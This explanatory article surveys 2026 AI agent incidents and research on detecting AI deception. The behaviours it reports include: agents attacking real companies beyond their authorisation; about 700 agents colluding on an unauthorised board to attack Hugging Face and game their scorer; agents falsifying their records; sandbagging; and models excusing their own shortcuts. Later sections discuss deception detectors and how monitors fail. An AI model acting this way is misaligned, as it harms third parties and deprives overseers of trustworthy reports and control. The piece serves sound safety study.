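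Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the investigators added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead much less often, as we would expect if it had made a reckless mistake about permission. Mythos 5's behaviour fits that explanation less well, because its stated reason for thinking the attack was harmless seems to have made little difference to what it did.

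### Seven hundred agents

The largest cluster of 2026 was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

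The 700 agents that took part in the attack might each have had the same idea, since many had the same kind of task and ran on the same model, or a few might have planned it and recruited the rest. The messages support recruitment. An agent acting as a coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The number of participants is therefore better evidence of how far a plan spread than of how many agents would have attacked on their own.

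They also reveal little about AI models in general. Redwood Research, a safety organisation whose researcher worked on the investigation, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The main participant was an internal OpenAI model that the company describes as highly persistent.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the software that scored them. METR concludes from the messages that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this software worked. Stealing answers would not have helped much, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which would make little sense if each was only trying to improve its own score.

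The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had found their answers in the intended way, so they worked on falsifying the records of what they had done. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could not have been reacting to getting caught by it. Their attempts to evade it make sense if they were acting on what they expected to happen. METR found falsified entries, all of them small, in about 7% of the records it examined. The agents' reasoning about the falsification was consistently about fooling the scorer, not people.

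The investigators could not run the main model themselves, so they could not repeat its decisions with different evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They saw that agents recognised the attack as outside their tasks and joined anyway, but could not test whether a solvable task or a plain warning would have stopped the agents.

### A pattern or several failures?

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports two views of these incidents as a group. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks similar behaviour at several companies suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected models to the internet by accident,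 and AISI did so on purpose. He says the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

These views are compatible, because Martin describes how the agents got access to real targets and Hobbhahn describes what they did with it. Even if the access had a different cause in each of four cases, it would still be informative if the agents used it every time.

The companies are not independent, however. They train their models in similar ways, often by rewarding them for completing difficult tasks, and the incidents mostly occurred in exercises that asked for hacking. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in the same article, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Similar behaviour at four organisations is therefore better evidence of a shared cause in how companies train and test models than of four systems separately arriving at the same hidden goal.

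The dates of the announcements also make the cluster look tighter than it was. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Most of those records came from models that had no opportunity to attack anyone, so the search does not show that the risk is about one in 100 million.

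Giving several models the same opportunity is a better way to measure the risk. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, while two newer Anthropic models did so in about 30%. This supports Hobbhahn's view that the problem is hard to eliminate, though it suggests that changes between models can reduce it. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so nobody knows how well the figures apply to real targets.

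### Checking the detectors

A working deception detector would save investigators much of this effort. Some researchers hope to build one that reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model is trying to mislead someone. To measure its detection and false alarm rates, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not have enough such examples.

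One difficulty is telling a deliberate strategy from a learned response. Researchers have trained models to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but such a model may have no aim beyond producing the response it learned. Another difficulty is role-play, since a model whose instructions describe a fictional character with a reason to lie may just be continuing the story. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, in which case a statement that contradicts its usual answer is not a lie.

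Suppose researchers test a detector on 100 examples labelled as deceptive, but 40 are really role-play. If the detector catches all of the role-play and half of the real deception, it flags 70 examples. The researchers will report a detection rate of 70%, although the rate for real deception is only 50%.

Examples from real use would help, but someone must still decide whether each one was deceptive. A model's written reasoning provides some evidence, as it did with Gemini. But Anthropic found that a monitor relying on such reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that its targets were simulated.

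Investigators increasingly use language models to judge behaviour because there is too much material for people to read. METR's team relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long records, though it describes the agents as often unreliable. If such models tend not to infer bad motives, their analysis could make misconduct look like a mistake.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) reports signs that models are reluctant to attribute malice to people. In its main scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place, and reports it. Models from several companies rated the doctor as more concerned for others, and less eager to harm the colleague, than human participants did.

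Another part of the study used a similar story about an insurance employee whose colleagues mislead customers, and asked judges to explain the employee's behaviour in their own words. Depending on what the employee did, between 8.5% and 16.3% of human answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of answers from Google's Gemma 4 12B. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55% and 93%. An irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair had little effect. The model could therefore identify a malicious motive but rarely suggested one without a specific reason.

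This doesn't show that the model was wrong. The employee is fictional, so there is no true motive to discover, and people may be too quick to suspect malice. It is also uncertain whether models are equally charitable when judging other models. When o3 graded records of its own sandbagging, it concluded that nobody would believe it had merely been confused. Kimi K2 Thinking was more generous to itself in a different test, where it had found a secret number by reading a file instead of working it out. Kimi called this legitimate 80% of the time when researchers asked about it as a continuation of the task, but never when they showed it the same record as an outside observer.

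To test whether a judge is too charitable or too harsh, researchers need cases where they know the answer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an attempt to make a matching pair of such cases. One model had to repay a friend but also had secret instructions to send money to an address that differed from the friend's by one letter. Another model repaid the friend honestly, and the researchers then replaced the friend's address with the lookalike throughout its record. Both records show money going to the wrong address, but a good judge should find only the model with the secret instructions guilty. The guilty label is still open to dispute, because that model was following its instructions.
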